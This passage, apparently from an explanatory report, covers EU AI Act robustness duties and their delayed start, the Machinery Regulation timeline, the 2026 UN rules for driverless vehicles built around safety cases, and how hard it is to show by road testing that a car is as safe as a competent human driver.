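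Article 15 also allows developers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. A robot that stops safely when someone moves the bin might therefore meet the requirement without learning to recover. This is sensible for an arm at a bench, where stopping is usually harmless, but not for a car in the fast lane. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. For example, an arm that starts avoiding one side of the bin will collect no new data there and may get steadily worse on that side.

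These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay largely to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. If a model is already on the market when the duties start, its maker can generally keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly. This gives companies some incentive to release early rather than put robustness first.

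Under the new regulation, Article 15 no longer applies directly to robots that count as machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains this change for manufacturers. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, which sells compliance training. A factory robot could therefore be subject to general machinery rules for about a year and a half before the specific AI requirements apply.

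### The new UN rules for driverless vehicles

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and their simulators must meet credibility criteria. They must also have an audited safety management system and monitor the vehicles' performance after release.

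Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules' approach as built around a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A forum session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website about vehicle rules, says that the drafts relied more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer therefore has to explain why its tests represent the roads where the car will drive, because a high success rate alone is not enough.

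OpenAI has described how to make a safety case for training new AI models, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. Those safety cases concern the containment and oversight of AI models, not people teaching robots.

UN News expected the vehicle rules to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The drafts consisted of two separate legal texts, so each date may be right for one of them.

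Requiring a car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver is a reasonable response to the argument about delay, because it rules out systems worse than the drivers they would replace. But meeting this standard is hard to prove by driving alone. If competent drivers had one serious crash per million kilometres (an invented figure), a manufacturer would need about three million representative kilometres without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its car was at least as safe. It might have to start again after a major change to the policy. The manufacturer can collect this evidence by monitoring cars after release, but other road users bear the risk while it does so.
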